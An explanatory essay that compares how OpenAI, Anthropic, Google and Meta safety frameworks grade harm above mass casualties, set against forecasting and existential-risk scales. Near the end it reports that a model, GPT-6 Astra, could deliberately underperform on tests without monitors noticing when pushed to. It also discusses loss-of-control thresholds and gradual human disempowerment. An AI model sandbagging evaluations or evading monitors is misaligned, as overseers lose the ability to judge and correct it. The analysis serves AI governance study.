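# How frontier AI safety frameworks grade severity above mass casualties

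## What lies above mass casualties on a severity scale?

Several companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, publish safety frameworks. Each framework lists the dangers the company takes most seriously, the tests it runs for them, and the safeguards it promises to put in place before it trains or releases a stronger model. These frameworks often set a minimum size of harm and apply their strictest rules only to dangers that could reach it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, covers "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

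A chemical attack that kills 2,000 people passes that test. So does human extinction, which would kill about four million times as many, and everything in between. Safety planners may have good reasons for treating the whole range alike, but judging those reasons requires knowing what the range contains. Forecasters, philosophers and health statisticians have named several levels of severity within it, but these levels correspond to each other less closely than their names suggest.

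### Severity, likelihood and thresholds

The severity of an outcome is how bad it would be if it happened, and its likelihood is the chance that it happens. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, but the second outcome would kill a million times as many people. A severity scale is a set of ordered grades for the outcome alone. Usage varies, and Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), introducing their edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, treat probability as one ingredient of how severe a risk is. Keeping the two separate allows people who disagree wildly about the chance of a disaster to agree on how bad it would be.

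Grades also differ from measured quantities such as deaths and dollars, which can be added, averaged and compared as ratios, because grades carry only an order. Averaging grades can hide differences in the risk of catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five grades, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" harm ran up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm lay above that, or above $100 billion of financial loss. These steps are far from equal, but the study also reports mean grades, which treat them as equal. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tied at a mean of 3.49, yet the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within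 five years, against 16.6 per cent for competition.

The highest grade in that study, 5, has no upper limit, so an event with 1.1 million deaths gets the same score as human extinction. The published figure of 21.5 per cent might therefore consist almost entirely of financial losses a little over $100 billion, or extinction might make up a substantial part of it.

The severity floor is the lower end of a scale, the smallest harm that a framework, law or model covers. A floor stated in deaths is a mass-casualty threshold, and in AI documents it ranges from about 50 deaths to thousands.

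A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's framework requires new safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has three such tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A model is in Tier 2 if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is in Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person. These tiers rank what a model can do, not whether the resulting attack would kill 500 people or 500 million. OpenAI puts biological tests first because biological threats could be more severe, but it applies that judgement to the category as a whole, and the tiers do not reflect it.

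### Published markers, from a pandemic to extinction

The COVID-19 pandemic is a recent example in this range. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, with a peak of 10.4 million in 2021. Excess deaths are those above the number that earlier trends would predict, so the figure includes both people killed by the virus and people who died because hospitals could not treat them. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths over the same period. The four-year total of excess deaths was less than 0.3 per cent of humanity but thousands of times the floors in AI frameworks. The pandemic wiped out nearly a decade of gains in life expectancy, but the world largely recovered within a few years, and by 2023 life expectancy was slightly below its 2019 level.

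Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term "global catastrophe", loosely by their own account, for a disaster that seriously damages human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, even if some part of the world escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points because they saw no need for an exact cut-off.

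Later writers have tended to treat the upper figures as a firm threshold. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, or more. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, also cites only the upper figures, alongside the Global Challenges Foundation's much higher threshold of a tenth of the world's population. These accounts make the book seem to set a lower bound, which it does not. The difference matters for COVID-19, whose excess deaths are well above 10 million but whose reported deaths fall in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left open. A floor of a few thousand deaths is lower than the toll of the earthquake they ruled out.

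One list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Humanity survived all of them. The term "global catastrophe" can include events from which humanity recovers, but it does not imply recovery.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, uses higher thresholds. In 2022 it asked 169 people about threats to humanity over the coming century. Of these, 80 were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts. The survey defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000, which could include a few thousand survivors. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, reports the results,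 and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, sets out the AI figures in detail.

The forecasters answered both questions for several hazards, so their answers can be compared to estimate how often they expected a catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, to end in extinction. By 2100, the median superforecaster put AI catastrophe at 2.13 per cent and AI extinction at 0.38 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. For nuclear weapons the figures were 4 per cent and 0.074 per cent, or 54 to one. AI experts answering about AI gave 12 per cent and 3 per cent, or four to one. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough ratio, and nobody has tested superforecasters over a horizon this long. Still, the two hazards rank in opposite order at the two levels of severity, since the superforecasters rated nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about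 five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Other forecasters set the threshold for near-extinction elsewhere. Questions on the prediction platform Metaculus, described in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021), required the population to fall by at least 10 per cent within five years and at least 95 per cent within 25. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 95 per cent loss would leave about 415 million, more than the present population of the United States. The institute's threshold is fewer than 5,000 survivors. Both thresholds could appear under the heading of extinction risk, although the maximum number of survivors is roughly 83,000 times higher under the Metaculus one.

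The Forecasting Research Institute has kept its 10 per cent marker in its current work and added a low one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050. The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by its end. The median expert gave this a 5 per cent chance by 2050 if AI advances rapidly and 1 per cent if it advances slowly. In deaths, the two markers differ by a factor of more than 16 million. About 61 million people died in 2023, on WHO's estimate, so between 3 and 4 per cent of humanity dies in any ordinary five years. If those deaths count towards the upper marker's tenth, the catastrophe itself would have to cause only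 the rest.

### Collapse, extinction and loss of control

A catastrophe at this scale can also cause civilisation to collapse, with the loss of its industry, institutions and knowledge, and the survivors may not rebuild. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines "unrecoverable collapse" numerically for a 2023 project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The term means either a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, around a hundredth of its actual size, or a population under one million. Either condition must begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years.

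A threshold of a million years makes the meaning of "unrecoverable" clear, but no one could carry out the test. It also implies that any shorter collapse counts as recoverable, including a dark age of 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have had writing. Perhaps that is right for someone thinking about the whole future of the species, but the 400 or so generations living through it would find the distinction hard to see.

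Rosenberg and colleagues treated unrecoverable collapse and extinction together as an "existential catastrophe". Other definitions are wider. Bostrom and Cirkovic, following a 2002 paper by Bostrom, define an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to make its quality of life permanently and drastically worse than it could have been. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Both definitions compare what happens with what might have happened instead, and neither mentions a number of deaths. Hadshar quotes Ord's definition and points out that it is strictly broader than what the 2022 tournament counted as extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* divides existential catastrophes into extinction, irrecoverable collapse short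 of extinction, and what it calls "more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

Permanent loss of human control also ranks above mass casualties, and it is the outcome that writers on AI most often have in mind. It means that humanity as a whole loses the power to decide its future and never gets it back. Company documents use "loss of control" for less severe events too. OpenAI uses the phrase for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which would include losing control of a single model for a weekend.

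Surveys commonly combine permanent disempowerment with extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the wording to survey a Harvard audience, reports that the AI researchers' median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent. Neither figure can be separated into extinction and disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the popular term "probability of doom" is similarly loose, since doom may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment depending on the speaker.

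### The markers on a logarithmic scale

The table places the markers on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in deaths is an equal step, based on a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Marker | Deaths | Steps (base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 | 1.7 |
| An attack that counts as "severe harm" for OpenAI | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Too small for a global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10,000 | 4.0 |
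| Start of the top grade (Saeri and colleagues) | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Large enough for a global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million | 7.0 |
| COVID-19 excess deaths, 2020–2023 (WHO) | 22.1 million | 7.3 |
| A tenth of humanity (Forecasting Research Institute) | 830 million | 8.9 |
| Near-extinction (Tamay) | 7.9 billion | 9.90 |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors (Hadshar) | just under 8.3 billion | 9.92 |
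| Extinction | 8.3 billion | 9.92 |

The 2,000-death attack is a third of the way up the scale, with 6.6 steps above it. The scale is useful for most of that distance. For example, it places COVID-19 much closer to the death of a tenth of humanity than to the smallest event in OpenAI's definition, which is not obvious from the raw numbers.

A logarithmic scale of deaths, on which each step is a tenfold increase, stops being useful near the top. The death of a tenth of humanity is only one step below the death of everyone. A 95 per cent loss is about two hundredths of a step below extinction, and the difference between 5,000 survivors and none would be too small to see on a chart. Yet differences in this range decide whether humanity recovers. A logarithmic scale of survivors makes them visible. The 415 million survivors of a 95 per cent loss are at 8.6, the million survivors of an unrecoverable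 collapse at 6.0, and 5,000 survivors at 3.7. Extinction has no value on this scale, because zero has no logarithm. A scale meant to distinguish mass death from extinction would work better if it switched from counting deaths to counting survivors somewhere above the loss of a tenth of humanity.

Neither count helps with the following case. Suppose that over twenty years governments and firms hand their armies, courts, power grids and budgets to AI systems, one sensible step at a time. Nobody dies as a result, output grows, and people live longer. Later the systems begin to run things in ways that most people detest, and no vote, strike or court order can ever change it. Because there are no deaths, this disaster has no place on the scale, and it meets none of the markers in the table. It also falls outside Rosenberg and colleagues' definition of unrecoverable collapse, since the economy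 and population are thriving. It does count alongside extinction under the wording that Grace and colleagues used, and it very plausibly counts under Ord's definition too.

One reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and so found the focus on extinction misleading. If this one person's estimate is even roughly right, a scale based on deaths leaves out a large share of the outcomes it was meant to rank.

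One fair objection is that losing control need not be bad. The institute's project also asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among those worried about AI and 2450 among the sceptics, and the institute noted that not all participants would necessarily see this as negative. The same reader wondered whether this outcome would include people deferring to AI advisers that really represent their interests. So the case above also depends on people's lives going much worse than they could have, and on nobody being able to undo it.

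Bostrom and Cirkovic's chart can classify a permanently disempowered world, though it has no units. It grades a risk by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by intensity, from imperceptible through endurable to "terminal". Terminal intensity covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss in quality of life, so permanent disempowerment falls in the same corner of the chart as extinction. The intensity axis can extend further, to conditions worse than death, such as permanent mind control.

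Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in" in the top grade of their rubric, alongside a million deaths. In a footnote they concede that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths, which is two steps higher on the logarithmic scale, but they offer no method for deciding between the two positions. Such a method would be hard to devise, because weighing deaths against lost freedom is a moral judgement, as is deciding how much worse extinction is than any disaster that leaves survivors.

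### Three senses of irreversibility

People often use "irreversible" to distinguish the most severe disasters from less severe ones. The word has at least three meanings, and a disaster can be irreversible in one sense but not the others.

An outcome can rank above mass casualties because the loss is permanent, meaning no later effort could restore what is gone. Every death is permanent in this sense, so a severity scale has to specify what is lost. Smallpox and other diseases killed much of the native population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Humanity's numbers have since recovered, but many of the peoples and languages never will. If the thing lost is humanity's future, nobody will be in a position to do better next time, so Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that trial and error is useless against existential risks. Nobody can observe permanence, so any usable test has to rest on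 something visible earlier, such as whether the survivors still have the people, knowledge and freedom to rebuild.

Severity above mass casualties can mean that nobody can stop the process once it has begun. An unstoppable process does not always do severe or permanent damage. By the spring of 2020 no government could have stopped the pandemic, yet most of the lost life expectancy later came back. Damage can also be permanent when the process could have been stopped, as when hunters take a century to exterminate a species. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control gives as an example a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. Such a model might be impossible to halt, but the damage it went on to do could be anywhere from trivial to terminal. If a process can't be stopped, every safeguard that depends on intervening has to work before the process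 starts.

The third meaning is that an event lastingly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that much of the damage from many kinds of disaster comes through second-order effects on social order, which links the risk of collapse to the risks of nuclear terrorism or pandemic disease. The added risk depends heavily on how long the effect lasts. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. Then a war, which may kill relatively few people, wrecks international cooperation and doubles the yearly chance. If the damage to cooperation lasts the whole century, the total rises to 18.1 per cent. If governments repair it after ten years, the total is 10.4 per cent.

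A disaster can also lower the odds of a larger one. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey doubted that an AI catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. Whether a given disaster raises or lowers the odds is an empirical question that can't be answered from its death toll.

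## How do AI companies define and grade severe harm?

Forecasters and philosophers have defined thresholds throughout the range from 50 deaths to extinction, but the companies that build frontier models have defined very few. OpenAI gives a minimum in deaths and dollars, Anthropic used to give one and now describes catastrophe in words, and Google and Meta rely on undefined adjectives. The companies also sort models or abilities into levels. These levels mostly grade what a model can do, although some have names like "High" and "Critical" that a newcomer could easily mistake for grades of harm.

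### OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. A footnote gives the minimum for severe harm and explains that OpenAI set it so high because it wants the most severe risks to get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". That reasoning seems to apply above the minimum too. Ten million deaths are thousands of times the minimum, so they would presumably warrant more attention than a harm that only just meets it.

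OpenAI uses severity as a pass-or-fail test when it decides which areas of ability to track closely. Once an area qualifies, the size of the harm plays no formal part. An area must meet five criteria, one of which is that some plausible chain of events in that area leads to harm above the floor. OpenAI must also be able to describe the chain and measure the abilities behind it. Someone with older tools, such as those of 2021, must be unable to cause the harm, and its effects must be either immediate or beyond repair. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI's ability to speed up AI research.

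Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if they open a "qualitatively new" route with no ready precedent. "Severe harm" means the same in both definitions, so the thresholds differ by novelty. Under a literal reading, a model that opened up a new way of killing 3,000 people would be Critical, while one that made an existing way of killing three million much easier would be High.

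The entry for biology and chemistry comes closest to separating High from Critical by the size of the harm. A model reaches High if it can help novices make known threats and Critical if it can help experts develop new ones, which is much the same as the tests for Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's governance framework. At High, OpenAI expects terrorist attacks with familiar agents to become more likely and more frequent. At Critical, it describes new agents comparable to those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and mentions "millions of deaths". No other entry gives a death toll, but this one only describes what might follow, and the test itself is still about what the model can do. A model also reaches Critical if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can produce an already regulated agent from start to finish without human help. The High level doesn't rule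 out millions of deaths either. The CDC's top class includes known diseases such as smallpox, so an attack with a known agent could in principle be as deadly as one with a new agent.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the company's first model at Critical, the top level, which it reached in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description covers what the model can do but doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would cause.

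OpenAI warns that at the Critical level, exploits "for all software" could lead to catastrophe, for instance through military or industrial systems. That warning fits the stricter test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which a model could reach Critical by finding such flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 OpenAI lowered that requirement to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but kept the warning about all software. A model that meets the newer test may therefore fall well short of the ability the warning describes.

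Critical is also an open top grade, meaning it is the highest grade and has no upper limit. OpenAI called Critical its framework's "highest level" in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, which did not reach that level. A successor to Astra that could break into ten times as many systems would therefore get the same grade as Astra.

OpenAI's entry for self-improvement has no harm figure. A model is at High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It is at Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and dangers could then appear faster than the company can spot them, with risks to human control of the system. The level is the same whether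 such an episode would end in temporary embarrassment for the company or in extinction.

The 2023 beta defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of "many individuals", explicitly including existential risk. In 2025 OpenAI made the lower threshold more exact by replacing "many" with "thousands". It also dropped the mention of existential risk, though extinction still falls within the definition.

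The beta also had four levels, which OpenAI called risk levels but already defined by ability. OpenAI dropped the lower two in 2025, the news site Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also dropped persuasion, which the newer version neither tracks nor lists among the abilities that need more research. In the beta, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, and OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. This entry came closest to describing a loss of political freedom without deaths.

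According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to fit the framework more closely to the abilities of future models and the settings in which they operate. The plans it describes cover monitoring, alignment and security, but do not include a new definition of severe harm.

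### Anthropic

Anthropic has replaced the numerical examples in its definition of catastrophic risk with a broader description. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, about the same minimum that OpenAI later chose. The current version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, defines it as roughly the worst that advanced AI could do. Its two examples are "existential threats" and a basic destabilisation of the world's systems. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and covers laws that set specific thresholds in separate documents.

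On a plain reading, Anthropic's threshold for severe harm is now much higher than it was in 2023. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would have matched the 2023 examples, but it would hardly destabilise the world's systems. Anthropic is also the only one of these four companies to name existential threats in its current definition of harm, but it lists them alongside destabilisation and requires nothing extra when a threat is existential.

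It is unclear whether the company meant to set a stricter standard, because it uses "catastrophic" more loosely elsewhere in the policy. The first of four capability thresholds in the policy's table covers AI systems that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Few chemical weapons that a handful of graduates could make could threaten global systems, so either "catastrophic" means something milder here or the threshold covers fewer weapons than it seems to.

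The second threshold, for new chemical and biological weapons, has the only concrete marker. A model reaches it if it can replace the experts on whom such weapons now depend. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could then design, test and spread a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic says in a footnote that it means weapons whose consequences could be "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

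This severity floor is far above mass casualties. WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths from COVID-19 is about 11,000 times the toll of an attack that kills 2,000 people, and the 7.0 million reported deaths are 3,500 times that toll. Anthropic doesn't say which count it means, and "consequences" presumably also covers economic loss and disruption. The floor applies to only one threshold, and that threshold has no upper limit, because "or worse" covers everything from a second COVID-19 to an engineered pandemic with no survivors, which would kill about 375 times as many people as COVID-19 did.

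Anthropic's other two thresholds don't specify an amount of harm. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use sabotage to permanently raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The sabotage itself might hurt nobody. The last threshold covers the automation of research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power between states, beginning with AI research. It includes a detailed test of speed and cost but, like OpenAI's entry for self-improvement, no estimate of harm.

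These four thresholds do not form a scale, and Anthropic has moved away from using one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic's first policy tied levels of ability to numbered sets of precautions called AI Safety Levels. The labels also applied to models, so a model could itself be "ASL-3", until Anthropic restricted them to safeguards in October 2024. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level one step ahead, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used the numbered levels only for its current protections.

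A numbered scale implies that a danger at level 4 is worse than one at level 3, and Anthropic never had an estimate of harm to support that. Replacing the numbers with a list of named abilities weakens that implication, but it also gives outsiders less to compare, and the text changes often. July's version was the ninth in under three years. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold for new weapons in a revision meant "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

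### Google

Google is the only one of the four companies to base its capability levels on two named degrees of harm. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a "critical capability level" is the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A "tracked capability level", new in this version, marks a heightened risk of harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework's glossary does not define "significant" or "severe".

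Google's framework has a tracked and a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both concern a model that helps people with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios. The main difference in wording is that the resulting attacks could do "significant" harm at the tracked level and "severe" harm at the critical level. An outsider can't tell whether a nerve-gas attack that killed 400 people would be significant or severe, and Google could move the line from 100 deaths to 100,000 without changing the text. The company may well have working definitions, since its testers have to decide which level a model has reached, but the framework doesn't include them.

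Google's critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation use another ambiguous phrase, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. Most people would consider that attack severe, and it is certainly severe by OpenAI's standards. The added expected harm (the toll multiplied by the added chance) is 100 deaths a year. The model has reached the level if Google means that severe events become more likely, but it may not have if Google means that the expected toll must itself be severe. On the second reading, the level combines likelihood and severity in one figure.

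The levels for loss of control fit the two sizes of harm badly. One of Google's two tracked levels is for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google's glossary says a tracked level means harm short of severe, yet people losing control of powerful AI is among the worst outcomes discussed in the field. This level probably marks the point where the danger begins. Google calls it a baseline above which such risks "may begin to arise", and it places the severe version at higher levels, where models speed up or take over AI research. This is a sensible way to set a warning threshold, but a model's grade does not show how bad the worst outcome could be.

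Google's gravest warning is about the higher of those two research levels. A model reaches that level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google says that unrestricted access to such a model could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the rapidly improving systems that might follow, and it recommends stricter security for this level than for any other. The security recommendations don't rank harm either, because they also reflect who might steal a model and how much the precautions would slow innovation. All five critical levels have "level 1" in their names, which leaves room for a level 2, but Google hasn't defined one so far.

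### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts instead with the catastrophic outcomes that the company wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta identifies "threat scenarios" that could cause it, and then the abilities a model would need for those scenarios. Meta argues that outcomes are more stable than abilities, which change as the technology advances. If any company's framework were to grade harm, it would most likely be one built this way.

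Meta's definition, however, is as vague as Google's. A catastrophic outcome has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects", with no figure for deaths or money. The three cybersecurity outcomes all involve large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", and the examples suggest that the loss can be fairly modest. One is an attack that holds a company to ransom or steals its most important intellectual property, and another is mass-produced fraud. Such crimes can cost billions, but a single company's trade secrets are unlikely to be worth the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI sets as its minimum.

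Meta distinguishes levels of harm from biological and chemical weapons. One outcome is the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skills. Another is the spread of "high-impact" weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled groups. A third is the development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties. Meta doesn't define medium or high impact, but their order is clear enough.

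The order then has no effect on the grade. Meta has three risk thresholds: "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical". A model is rated high if its release could substantially contribute to any of the threat scenarios. It is rated critical if continuing to develop it could do so, or if its release could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta has no way to reduce the risk in the planned setting. The grade depends on how much the model adds and at what stage. A model that could help a small cell make a medium-impact chemical weapon is rated high, and so is one that could help a well-funded group create a new pandemic agent.

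Severity affects Meta's grades in only one place. A model can also be critical if it introduces new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". This is the closest any of the four frameworks comes to a special rule for harms of unlimited size. However, it depends on whether Meta can characterize and bound the risk rather than on the size of the harm, so a danger that Meta could confidently cap at a billion deaths would not qualify.

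Meta deliberately defines its two loss-of-control outcomes by the controls that fail, not by the harm that follows. The outcomes are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system before release and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta reasons that many of the eventual harms aren't foreseeable, while a company can already identify and test the controls that would have to fail first. It assumes that if those controls failed, catastrophe would follow sooner or later. This approach may be prudent, but it puts a damaging accident that engineers contain within a month in the same category as the permanent end of human self-government.

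### What the levels rank

| Framework | Severity floor | Grades | What separates the grades | Larger harms it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Death or severe harm of "many" people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Low, medium, high, critical | Model ability | Existential risk, in the definition; millions of deaths, in a note on weapons |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High, critical | Model ability and the novelty of the threat | Millions of deaths, in a note on biological weapons |
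| Anthropic, 2026 | No number | Four thresholds, unranked | Kind of ability | Existential threats, in the definition; COVID-19 or worse, for new weapons |
| Google, 2026 | No number | Tracked, critical | Model ability, and "significant" or "severe" harm | A possible catastrophe from automated AI research |
| Meta, version 2 | No number | Moderate or lower, high, critical | How much the model contributes, and at what stage | New risks whose severity Meta cannot bound |

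None of these frameworks has a separate grade for harm far above the minimum it covers. They mention larger harms mostly in definitions and explanatory notes, which don't change a model's grade. The interpretation that the levels rank ability rather than harm therefore holds for OpenAI and, with a small exception, for Meta. It needs qualifying for Anthropic, because the size of a possible pandemic helps determine which weapons count towards its second threshold. Google's two levels for weapons contradict it, because on paper they differ almost entirely in the size of the harm. But those levels only separate significant from severe harm, at the lower end of the range, and don't distinguish between larger harms.

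Even when a higher level does mean greater danger, the increase may be in the likelihood of harm rather than its severity. A model that helps novices make known weapons increases the number of people who could attack, while one that helps experts invent new weapons increases the damage each attack could do. OpenAI grades the first High and the second Critical, but this order may not match the order of expected deaths. Suppose a High model enables 10,000 more people to make a weapon that kills 1,000, and a Critical model enables ten more experts to make one that kills ten million. If each of these people has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of carrying out an attack, the High model leads to an average of one attack and 1,000 deaths a year. The Critical model leads to an average of one attack every 1,000 years, but 10,000 deaths a year. If the experts' weapon killed 500,000 people instead, the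 Critical model's average would fall to 500 deaths a year, half the High model's, but the grades would not change.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much ability a model adds. For biological weapons, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Google's is a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is the best AI models of 2023. A model could therefore add a great deal by one company's standard and less by another's, even if the attack it makes possible is the same.

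The thresholds for automated AI research also differ. OpenAI's is a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, or five times the pace of 2024. Anthropic's is double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI, or two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold. Neither company says how much more harm the faster pace would do.

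### The case for grading ability

This approach makes sense because the companies must decide whether to release a model before it has harmed anyone, when they can test what it does but not measure the consequences. OpenAI tracks an area closely only if tests can measure abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". OpenAI's two levels are also thresholds that its own staff can check.

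Harm depends on much besides the model. Suppose a model can help design a dangerous virus. If the people who use it fail in the laboratory, nobody dies. If they succeed but doctors contain the outbreak in one city, the toll might be 5,000. If the virus spreads around the world, it might be tens of millions. The model and its test results are identical in all three cases, so a grade based on the final toll would partly measure how well hospitals and border controls worked. Meta similarly notes that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves many things outside the model.

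Defining thresholds by a model's abilities also lets companies build in early warning, which they couldn't do with death counts. OpenAI treats High self-improvement as the point by which it should have made real progress on the safety research and security that Critical would require. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly before each critical level so that a model doesn't pass that level between two rounds of tests.

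The strength of this case depends on the tests, and some of them are getting harder to rely on. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July the company changed its newer threshold for automated research and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic also decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down enough to keep overall progress flat.

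A model may also hide what it can do, which testers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, so a low score on a test of ability is weaker evidence than it used to be. The finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, because OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors, and in other tests it respected safety limits better than its predecessor. Google also warns that attackers trying to misuse a model may put far more effort into drawing out its abilities than the company puts into testing them.

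An unreliable test of ability is still better than no test, and nobody can test for harm. But that doesn't justify treating all harm above the floor alike. All four companies already judge severity when they choose which abilities to test. Google defines its critical levels by tracing the main paths to severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. OpenAI describes possible harm beside every threshold, and one description mentions "millions". Anthropic names a pandemic. A company could sort these scenarios into thousands of deaths, tens of millions of deaths, and harm with no recovery, and still test the same abilities.

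Assigning a threshold to a severity grade would be rough but feasible for biological weapons, since epidemiologists can estimate how far a given kind of agent might spread. It would be harder for automated AI research, because the harm would come from later systems with abilities that nobody has tested yet. An honest analyst might have to put the same threshold in every grade, from a brief scare to extinction.

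## Do company frameworks treat irreversible harm separately?

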